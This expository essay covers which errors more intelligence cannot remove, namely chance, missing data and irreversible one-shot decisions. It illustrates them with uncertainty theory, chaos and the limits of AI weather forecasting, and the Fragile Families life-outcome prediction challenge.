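# Errors that superhuman AI may be unable to avoid: chance, missing data and one-shot decisions

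## Which errors more intelligence cannot remove

A superhuman AI system outperforms the best human experts at a given task, but it still makes mistakes. Some come from weak reasoning, in which the system had the relevant facts but drew the wrong conclusion. A more intelligent system would have done better. Other mistakes arise because the outcome depends on chance, the data needed to settle the question does not exist yet, or the system must act without a rehearsal or a second attempt. Weather forecasters, drug developers and rocket engineers have long worked under these limits, which also apply to AI systems that act in the world, including any that come to surpass people at every task. Distinguishing these mistakes from failures of reasoning requires some concepts from statistics and decision theory.

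### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

When a doctor prescribes an antibiotic and the patient has a severe allergic reaction, whether the decision was bad depends on what the doctor could have known. If the patient's record listed the allergy, or a cheap test would have shown it, the doctor made an avoidable error. If the patient had never taken the drug, no test existed, and the infection was dangerous enough to justify the usual small risk, the prescription was right and the reaction was bad luck. A bad decision can also turn out well, as when someone drives home drunk and arrives safely.

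An error is unavoidable, as the term is used here, if the best use of all obtainable information would still have led to it. Information is obtainable if someone could have gathered it before the decision was due, with effort and expense that the stakes would justify. An error can be unavoidable in this sense even if something could have prevented the harm. For example, a doctor could avoid causing allergic reactions to antibiotics by never prescribing them, but would lose more patients to infections.

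This standard is stricter than acting sensibly on one's own beliefs. Decision theorists call an action Bayes-optimal if it has the lowest expected loss given what the decision-maker believes. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, stress that this kind of optimality is subjective and does not guarantee that the beliefs match reality. A doctor with false beliefs about allergies can act optimally on them and still do avoidable harm to patients whom a better-informed colleague would have spared.

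### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians and engineers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is what they treat as chance, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but they could not look up the result of the toss in any book.

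Let Y be the number of heads in two fair coin flips. Y is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The best guess is the average, 1, and the variance (the average squared distance from that guess) is 0.5. Suppose someone sees the first coin land heads. Y must then be 1 or 2, so the best guess rises to 1.5. That guess is off by 0.5 either way, so the squared error is 0.25. If the first coin lands tails, the best guess is 0.5 and the squared error is again 0.25. Seeing the first coin therefore removes half of the variance. The other half comes from the second coin, which the observer has not seen.

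The same split holds for any quantity Y with a finite variance and any piece of information X:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X])

Here E stands for an average and the vertical bar means "given". E[Var(Y|X)] is the variance that remains, on average, after learning X. Var(E[Y|X]) is the variance of the best guess across different values of X, so it measures how much learning X helps. In the coin example each comes to 0.25. If X stands for all the information a predictor has, E[Var(Y|X)] is the irreducible error, which is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with that information. More intelligence can bring a worse predictor's error down to this level, but reducing it further requires new information.

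Variance is the right measure of uncertainty only when the penalty for an error grows with the square of its size. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the decision at stake should determine how uncertainty is measured, and the two coins illustrate this. Seeing the first coin doesn't help someone who wins a prize only for naming the exact sum, because they have an even chance of winning beforehand, by guessing 1, and still have an even chance afterwards.

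In machine learning, the unknown X is often a property of the world that a model has to estimate, and Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) write the formula in that form in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is tossed once, and every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The overall chance of heads is one half and the variance is 1/4, the same as for a fair coin. But the formula splits this variance into 1/6 from chance and 1/12 from ignorance of the bias, which a long record of earlier tosses would remove. The distinction may not matter to someone who cares only about the next toss, as *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) observes.

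The distinction between chance and ignorance starts to matter when there are many tosses. A fair coin lands heads ten times running about once in 1,024 attempts, and the coin of unknown bias does so once in 11. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warn in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on structural safety, that ignorance can link events in this way even though an analyst has treated them as independent. If ten bridges are designed using the same estimate of the wind and it is too low, all ten are too weak. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, note that the two kinds of uncertainty often coexist in engineering. Engineers treat the wind as random, they write, but estimate its statistics from historical records, so more data improves their understanding of the randomness itself.

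### Irreducible, given which measurements?

Irreducible error depends on what information is available, so a new measurement can lower it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a die roll, which is pure chance if no other variables are known but would be deterministic if every relevant physical quantity were measured. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same thing with two groups of data points that overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. However, a model with more features needs more data to fit, so some of what looked like chance becomes ignorance until those data are collected.

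In some cases, physics limits how far errors can be reduced. Haußmann and colleagues point out that in standard quantum mechanics, no additional variable would let anyone predict when a radioactive atom will decay. In most practical problems, the necessary measurement is conceivable, but nobody can make it well enough or soon enough, as is usual with chaotic systems such as the atmosphere. A superhuman AI could help by working out what to measure or by designing a better instrument, but someone would still have to take the measurement before the decision.

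Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen define the two kinds of uncertainty relative to the modeller. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, and aleatory (or "aleatoric") if the modeller foresees none. The label therefore depends on who is judging and when. They still keep the distinction because it shows where further work could reduce uncertainty.

In a more recent critique, Bickford Smith and colleagues find that machine-learning researchers use each of the two words for several different mathematical quantities. They argue that "irreducible" has a definite meaning only once the loss, the learning method and the policy for gathering data are fixed. Even unlimited data can leave a question open if it is the wrong data or if the method cannot use it properly.

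Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, show how far definitions of epistemic uncertainty diverge. Suppose a learner has ruled out every possibility except that a coin always lands heads or that it always lands tails. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it is defined by how many remain. The labels are even harder to apply in conversation. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the ambiguity looks irreducible until the chatbot asks which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues still accept "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as shorthand, provided that writers define them.

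A system's own estimate that an error was due to chance is weak evidence that the error was unavoidable. In *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained an ensemble of neural networks on artificial data whose true noise they knew. In one region, the noise was close to zero but the underlying curve was hard to learn. The networks got the curve wrong there, and their estimates attributed the resulting errors to noise in the data, while their estimated uncertainty about the curve stayed low.

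### Doubt about the variables themselves

Some researchers add a third category, for doubt about whether a model contains the right variables at all. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023), a paper on automated driving from the engineering company Bosch, explains it with a universe of two planets. If the planets were perfect points, Newton's laws and the starting conditions would fix every later position. Real planets are lumpy, so the point model is slightly off. This error is epistemic uncertainty, because better knowledge of how the planets' mass is distributed would correct it. An observer could instead record positions over time and state only the odds of finding a planet in a given region. Within that model, the exact position is a matter of chance. Now suppose the planets move in a way that contradicts both models, because of an unsuspected third planet. Gansch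 and Adee call the possibility of such surprises ontological uncertainty, and argue that developers of vehicles for open roads can never wholly dismiss it.

In *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, Fauriat (2026) argues that the error bars on a forecast do not account for what the analyst left out. (Fauriat discloses that a language model wrote the article's prose.) Fauriat borrows an old philosophical example in which a turkey that is fed every morning grows steadily more confident of the next meal, and is most confident just before the holiday on which the farmer kills it. Fauriat concludes that more computing power hides this problem rather than solving it.

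That seems to me too strong if it means that intelligence is no help.

The turkey's feeding record contained no warning, but a turkey that knew what farms are for could have seen the danger. A more capable reasoner can draw on more of what people already know and consider more possible causes, so it should have fewer blind spots of this kind. Fauriat's argument does support the narrower claim that no reasoner can certify, using only its own model, that it has no blind spots left.

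### Four sources of error

Despite the criticism, it is still useful to ask what would reduce this uncertainty and whether anyone could get it in time. Thinking alone is enough when someone already has the information but has misused it. Haußmann and colleagues give unstable training and wrong modelling assumptions as examples from machine learning, and calculation errors belong in the same group. Thinking cannot remove errors in the same way when they come from chance, missing data, unprecedented conditions without feedback, or irreversible action.

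Thinking can reduce the error due to chance to the irreducible level, but no further. Anyone who has seen one of the two coins faces a variance of 0.25, however intelligent they are. Reducing the error due to missing data requires observation. Intelligence helps by getting more out of each observation and choosing the most informative one to make next, so a better reasoner needs fewer observations but usually still needs some.

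Unprecedented conditions are harder, because the existing record may not apply. Hüllermeier and Waegeman imagine that someone swaps the coin for another partway through a series of tosses. The record of the old coin, however long, is then little help in predicting the new one. Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the examples a system was trained or tested on. According to Haußmann and colleagues, more data from the old conditions do not solve the problem, which typically requires new data, recalibration or explicit knowledge of the domain. Thinking can contribute that knowledge, since a good theory may still hold in new conditions, as Newton's laws hold for lumpy planets as well as point-like ones. But only feedback from the new conditions can confirm that the theory holds, and on a first attempt that feedback comes after the decision.

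An action is irreversible if those affected cannot undo its effects without unacceptable expense or harm, and a situation is one-shot if a failed attempt removes the chance of another. Irreversibility increases the harm an error does without changing its probability. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) scores a learning agent by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent with a 99% chance at each of a hundred steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

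An agent also cannot rely on trial and error to gather data when its mistakes are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing it knows distinguishes them. No algorithm can guarantee a good result. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a related result about agents that explore enough to become optimal in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Unless the world offers near-maximal reward forever, the agent is certain to eventually be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction, which the paper calls incapacitation.

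These theorems concern agents that must be ready for almost any world. A system that starts with sound physics and a large store of human experience can rule out many dangerous actions without trying them. When it doesn't know whether an action is safe, both papers by Plaut's group propose that it ask a mentor who does. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in general an agent must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also show that it can ask less and less often, while its risk approaches the mentor's, if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones and the mentor's way of acting is learnable. This guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it is limited by what the mentor knows, and the mentor also has to guess about an action that nobody has tried and no theory covers.

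## Weather forecasts: chaos, and storms missing from the record

Weather forecasters face two of these limits. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather grow into large errors in the forecast. The most dangerous storms are also so rare that the record may contain nothing like the next one. Better reasoning has still improved forecasts a great deal. In the past few years, neural networks trained on past weather have overtaken the best physics-based models on many standard measures, even though they start from much the same estimates of current conditions.

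### How small errors grow

A forecast starts from an estimate of the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at each point on a grid. The estimate is always slightly wrong, because instruments are imprecise and leave gaps between them. In a chaotic system, a small error multiplies by roughly the same factor in every interval of time. If an error of size e doubles every T days, it grows to e × 2^(t/T) after t days. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some larger size E, which happens after

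t = T × log₂(E/e)

When forecast errors double every two days, making measurements twice as accurate extends the useful forecast by two days. Ten more days would require measurements 32 times as accurate, and twenty more days would require them to be 1,024 times as accurate.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, works through the simple case of a pinball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is at least 5 cm. If two launches differ by a tiny sideways distance d, the two paths hit the first disk at slightly different angles because the disk is curved, and they leave it in directions that differ by at least 2d/R radians. When they reach the next disk, they are at least 2dL/R apart, which is at least five times the original distance.

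Each further bounce multiplies the distance by at least five. If the launches differ by the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, the paths are at least 2.4 cm apart after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path led to the centre of the next disk, the other would miss it. Even a player who perfectly understood the game's simple geometry could not predict where the ball would go next.

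AI Impacts treats an atom's width as the finest placement that physics allows, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more precise position means a less precise velocity. But for an object as heavy as a pinball, the principle would allow a much more precise launch, which would make perhaps ten more bounces predictable. This correction changes little, because each additional bounce requires five times more precision. To predict 24 bounces as well as 12, a player would have to place the ball to within about a four-thousandth of the width of a proton.

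### The two-week limit

If errors grew at a fixed rate, forecasting would have no final limit, because each improvement in measurement would add the same extra time. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued for a stronger claim, that there is a limit which better measurement cannot remove. Errors in small features of the weather, such as gusts and individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storm systems, and they spread to the larger scales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error the size of a large storm takes five days to ruin a forecast. An error half that size takes two and a half days to grow to the size of the storm, an error a quarter the size takes a day and a quarter to grow to half the size, and so on. However small the first error, the total time is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ..., which never exceeds ten days. Better measurement therefore adds less and less time,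 eventually only hours and then minutes. Many researchers now reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger claim.

The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be forecast is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Lorenz later accepted that his own model left out processes that matter for estimating the limit. Subsequent work with physics-based models has changed the figure only modestly. By one estimate, cutting the errors in today's starting data tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

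Vonich and Hakim challenge the limit with GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind that forecasts the world's weather in six-hour steps. They ran forecasts from 732 start times, midnight and noon on every day of 2020, and compared each with a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model). Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how each starting value affected the later error. They adjusted the starting values slightly to reduce that error, ran the forecast again, and repeated this hundreds of times while lengthening the forecast from two days to fourteen.

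The adjusted starting states cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and adjusted the starting states over 32 days. Those forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and met the usual standard of usefulness for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as the errors that weather analyses typically contain, so the observations did not rule out the new starting states.

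Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim found each starting state by working back from the weather it was then used to predict. Forecasters could apply the average adjustment across all the dates in advance, but that reduced the error by only 1 to 2%. Some of the remaining adjustment made up for faults in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, though some of the difference arose because Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted data. They present their result as proof that such starting states exist, and leave open whether anyone can find them in time.

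A second paper, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason to doubt that AI models can test Lorenz's claim at all. When researchers very slightly change the starting state of a physics-based model, its forecasts separate explosively at first, as Lorenz argued they should, but AI models were already known to separate slowly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that four newer AI models, which generate many possible forecasts instead of one, also fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale errors, though it covers only one start date. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it reconstructed conditions up to 6.5 days in the past. That should be practically impossible, because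 friction and mixing destroy the traces of earlier weather.

They attribute all this to the training data, which leave out small and fast-changing features. To test the idea, they used a set of equations in which 8 slow variables represent large weather systems and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. They trained networks of identical design on versions of the data that differed in completeness. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks given the complete data behaved much more like the true equations, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

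Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off with real weather. Its developers released four versions, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days. Small changes to the starting state also grew much faster in the 1-hour version. Part of the drop may come from the 1-hour version taking 24 steps to cover a day, because each step can add an error. The 1-hour version also produces more small-scale variation than the reanalysis data it was trained on. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that its fast error growth is the real butterfly effect.

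The true limit is therefore unsettled. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. In that case, the atmosphere could be predictable for a month, and the AI models' lack of a butterfly effect would be realistic. If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, the AI models have learned the average influence of the small scales without the errors that come with it, so a long-lived forecast inside such a model does not show that the real atmosphere is as predictable. Vonich and Hakim did score their forecasts against the real weather of 2020, but they also fitted the starting states to that weather. The two-week figure rests largely on physics-based models, which also approximate the small scales, so they cannot settle the question either. Forecasts issued in advance that stayed useful well past two weeks would be much stronger evidence, but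 nobody has yet produced them by this method.

### What better models have gained

Better models have made forecasts much more accurate within the two-week limit. Google DeepMind tested its WeatherNext Cyclones model on storms from 2023 to 2025 in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, published in August 2026. The model's forecasts of a storm's track, strength and size had an average advantage of a day or more over those of leading operational models so, for example, its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as their two-day ones. Operational forecasting had improved by a similar amount over the previous decade. Adding the model's predictions to a weighted average of several models' forecasts also made that average substantially more accurate.

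WeatherNext Cyclones achieved this with far coarser input than regional hurricane models use. DeepMind's researchers conclude that coarse data contain more information about a storm's strength than anyone had recognised. Some of the error in earlier forecasts of strength came from models making poor use of their measurements, although it had looked like a result of poor measurements.

When chaos rules out a single confident forecast, forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting states or in random choices made along the way. If a fifth of them show the hurricane coming ashore at a given city, the forecaster can put the chance at about one in five. Conventional ensembles have around 50 members, while WeatherNext Cyclones can run 1,000. Larger ensembles are more likely to include rare outcomes. Suppose a storm has a 1-in-200 chance of suddenly turning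 towards a city, and the model gets that chance right. An ensemble of 50 would contain no such turn 78% of the time, while an ensemble of 1,000 would miss it less than 1% of the time. The larger ensemble can warn the city that the turn is possible, but forecasters still won't know which way the storm will go.

### Storms that the training data lack

AI weather models typically learn from a reanalysis that begins in 1979, and four decades is a short time to observe the most extreme weather possible. Climate scientists call an extreme event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but so rare that the record contains no example, as *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* explains. A forecaster with the right theory could predict such a storm several days ahead, so chaos is not the main difficulty. The question is whether a model can learn that theory from weaker storms.

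Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by creating gray swans artificially. They trained versions of an AI model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had the full data. For another, they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data, so as a control they trained a third version with a random quarter removed and the strong storms left in. They then tested all of them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

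The full version and the control forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though both made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms failed to forecast this growth. For Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, all its forecasts had the storm weakening at first and then slowly recovering to about Category 3. When Sun and colleagues started this version from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it weakened the storm back towards the range in that data. Nothing in the output indicated a problem, and ordinary testing would not have revealed it either, because all three versions were about equally good at forecasting everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of storms.

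The training data for the failed version still contained many powerful storms outside the tropics, with pressures just as low. These did not help, probably because they draw their energy from a different source and their winds relate to pressure differently. Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean harmed the forecasts much less. A version trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific, but with those from the Atlantic, still forecast that all 13 Pacific test storms would intensify, and for 3 of them it did about as well as the version with full data. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another, but could not generalize from weak tropical cyclones to strong ones.

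*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the rain that caused Dubai's floods of April 2024. The rain was about twice the regional maximum in the training data, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review of the field, yet the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead. The proposed explanation is that the training data contained dynamically similar storms from other parts of the world.

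### Are physics-based models better at breaking records?

A physics-based model has no special difficulty with record-breaking weather, because the equations for the motion of air are the same as on an ordinary day. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether this gives physics-based models an advantage over AI models. For each point on a global grid and each month of the year, they found the most extreme values between 1979 and 2017, then collected every case in 2020 that went beyond them. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single event can count several times at neighbouring points.

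Zhang and colleagues compared AI models with HRES, the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Most of the AI models were more accurate across all weather over land, but HRES beat all of them on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap on forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

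Several later papers dispute the comparison. The AI models in it each give a single forecast, and developers often train such models to minimize the average squared error. A model does this best by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 42°C and a 90% chance of reaching 36°C, the best forecast by this standard is 36.6°C. On the days that do reach 42°C, that forecast will be 5.4 degrees too low, even if it reflects the true odds exactly. HRES instead computes one possible course of events, which will sometimes include the record.

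Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that a fair test must compare whole ranges of forecasts. The AI ensembles they tested forecast record heat better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble in every region and at every lead time they examined, and missed fewer records. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports the same advantage for most of the variables it tested, including in conditions beyond local historical records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scores forecasts by how informative they are instead of by their raw values, and finds that even AI models that produce a single forecast do better in most settings.

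The averaging of outcomes may not explain everything that Zhang and colleagues found. Averaging should do the least harm in the first day or two of a forecast, when possible outcomes differ least, yet HRES had its largest advantage then. HRES was also more accurate in the cases where a model had itself forecast a record. But Zhang and colleagues expected ensemble models to share the weakness, because these learn from the same data, and the tests from October 2026 are strong evidence against that. The newer models evidently can forecast local records well, but many such records, like the rain in Dubai, have counterparts elsewhere in the training data. Sun and colleagues set a harder test by removing strong cyclones anywhere in the world from the training data, and success with local records does not show that a model would pass it.

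Weather records can also include storms but understate their strength, as happens with tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 2025. Storm positions could be scored for 41 of the 2025 cyclones, and Google DeepMind's FGN model predicted them better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of those storms. But FGN and a second AI model, GenCast, underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference data. Even after further training on better data, the AI models forecast storms about as strong as those in the reanalysis they had first learned from, which is known to understate the peak winds of cyclones.

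Better records can correct this kind of error. *TCBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for cyclone forecasts, found that coarse data limit both AI and physics-based forecasts of a storm's strength, and that models trained specifically for extreme events do much better. DeepMind trained WeatherNext Cyclones on general weather data and on a database of historical cyclones, which contained information the general-purpose models had lacked.

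### Whether simulation can supply the missing storms

A physics-based model might be able to simulate a storm that appears in no record. Zhang and colleagues propose several remedies, including training on simulated extremes, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026). If researchers relied on chance alone to produce these extremes, they would have to simulate about ten thousand years of weather to collect ten once-in-a-thousand-years heat waves.

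Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, estimated the probability of rare heat waves with less computation. They ran 400 simulations side by side in a simplified climate model. At intervals, a fast AI model forecast which simulations were heading for a heat wave over France or the US Midwest. The method copied those simulations and dropped the others, weighting each copy so that the final probabilities stayed correct. The estimates matched those from 50,000 simulations run without any selection, and for the rarest events the method needed up to about a hundred times less computation. The AI model could not have produced these estimates alone, because when it generated the weather itself, it got the frequency of heat waves wrong even for events that come once a decade.

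Researchers can also use a weather model to construct a specific disaster. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north to Canada in 2022. They made small changes to the simulated weather two days before landfall until the storm turned west and struck the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was 919 hectopascals, considerably lower than Sandy's 940. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced a storm close to this one. Hakim and Agrawal note that their model's grid is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, and that the method doesn't show how likely such a storm is.

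Simulated storms can teach an AI model only what physicists already know about extremes. That could be enough to fill the gap that Sun and colleagues created, because the physics of Category 5 cyclones is reasonably well understood. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe the formulas that approximate clouds and other small-scale processes as the leading source of uncertainty in physics-based models. If one of those formulas fails in an unprecedented storm, every simulated example of that storm will contain the error, and an AI model trained on those examples will learn it. Lancelin and colleagues say that their work does not address how faithfully their climate model's rare events represent the real world.

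Forecasters can combine AI and physics-based models. The review of extreme-weather forecasting describes a physics-based regional model, applied to the July 2023 floods in northern China, that took the weather conditions at its borders from the AI model Pangu-Weather. It gave useful forecasts of the heaviest rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the border conditions came from a conventional global model.

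### What chaos implies for superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits how well any mind can do some tasks, so that even a superintelligence would not do much better at them than people. By a superintelligence they mean a mind with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and to which nothing would be uncertain. Heninger and Johnson answer that exact prediction needs exact starting conditions, which no instrument can provide, and that in a chaotic system, predictions made from approximate starting conditions soon stop being even approximately right.

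They allow that intelligence can still help with chaotic systems. A forecaster who cannot predict a system's exact path can often predict its statistics, as climatologists do for the weather in an average July. A superintelligence might also find patterns that people have missed. They also suggest, more tentatively, that chaos in the brain could make people harder to predict and so harder to manipulate.

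Critics have mostly accepted the physics but denied that much follows from it. Their main reply is that a capable planner can choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. People live with the weather by building roofs and storing food as well as by forecasting. AI Impacts' own page on pinball describes a partly chaotic game that professional players win consistently. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it safely, so it spends little time among the disks, where nobody can predict its path.

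The critics add that if chaos meant that more intelligence soon stops helping, it would also have meant that people could not learn to cross oceans or travel to the Moon, because chaos was just as common then. To show that a superintelligence could do little more than people can, someone would have to establish that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and chaos theory doesn't imply that.

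A bolder objection is that chaos makes systems easier to steer, since small pushes have large effects. Rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum, a standard example of a chaotic system, steadily upright. Steering the weather with small, well-aimed pushes would be harder. The controller would have to stay connected to the atmosphere and act faster than errors grow. It would also need precise knowledge of the atmosphere's current state, which forecasters lack.

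The critics are right that limits on prediction do not necessarily limit what can be achieved. But Heninger and Johnson's point still holds wherever every available plan depends on the chaotic event itself. Even a city with sea walls and shelters that will serve in any hurricane may have to decide three days before landfall whether to evacuate a hospital, when moving the patients is itself dangerous. If the best possible forecast gives a one-in-five chance of a direct hit, and that chance is high enough to justify moving them, about four out of five such evacuations will turn out to have been unnecessary, however intelligent the forecaster.

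## Life outcomes and world events: what the data leave out

There are no known equations for how a child will do at school or whether a government will fall, as there are for the motion of air, so forecasts about people rely on patterns in what has happened to other people. Such forecasts are often poor even when the data are detailed. Chance and missing facts both contribute to the error, and it is hard to tell how much of it a better forecaster could remove.

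### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017, sociologists at Princeton University ran a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge to measure how well anyone could predict the course of individual lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had surveyed the families when the child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, and contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

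The researchers had also surveyed the families when the child was 15, but outsiders had not yet seen those answers. The organisers released six outcomes from that survey for half of the families and asked contestants to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training.

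The organisers scored the 160 teams by R², the fraction by which predictions reduce the total squared error compared with guessing the average for everyone. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.19 means that the typical error in predicting a child's grades was only about 10% smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

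A model with four variables did nearly as well as the winners and better than many other entries. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, when the child was 9.

The teams used a wide range of methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, and all the teams made their largest errors on the same families. One would expect this if the data did not contain the answer, but it could also happen if every team missed the same pattern, as hurricane forecasters did when they underestimated how much they could learn about a storm's strength from coarse weather data. The agreement is therefore only moderate evidence that a much better analyst would also have failed.

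### Why the predictions missed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for the causes by interviewing 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the prediction of the best algorithm. They split the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²]

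Here Y is a child's grade average, X is everything the survey recorded up to age 9, and f(X) is the algorithm's prediction. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, here the variation in grades among children with identical records. The second term, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error, measures how far the prediction is from the true average for children with the same record. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error.

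Some irreducible error came from events after the last survey. A girl the paper calls Bella had a stable childhood, and the algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4. Then her father died and her mother became depressed, and at 15 Bella reported an average of 1.50. The error for Charles, who attended an online school, came from a less serious event. During the one term that counted, he studied in the basement, where he often played video games. He reported an average of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15, and his grades recovered after his mother banned him from working there.

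Other irreducible error came from facts that the survey missed or recorded too coarsely. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning and her grandparents helped her enrol in a better school. The survey recorded little of this, and her grade average was 3.75, above the predicted 3.04. Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The algorithm could not distinguish her from children with milder troubles, so it predicted an average of 2.71 when hers was 1.25.

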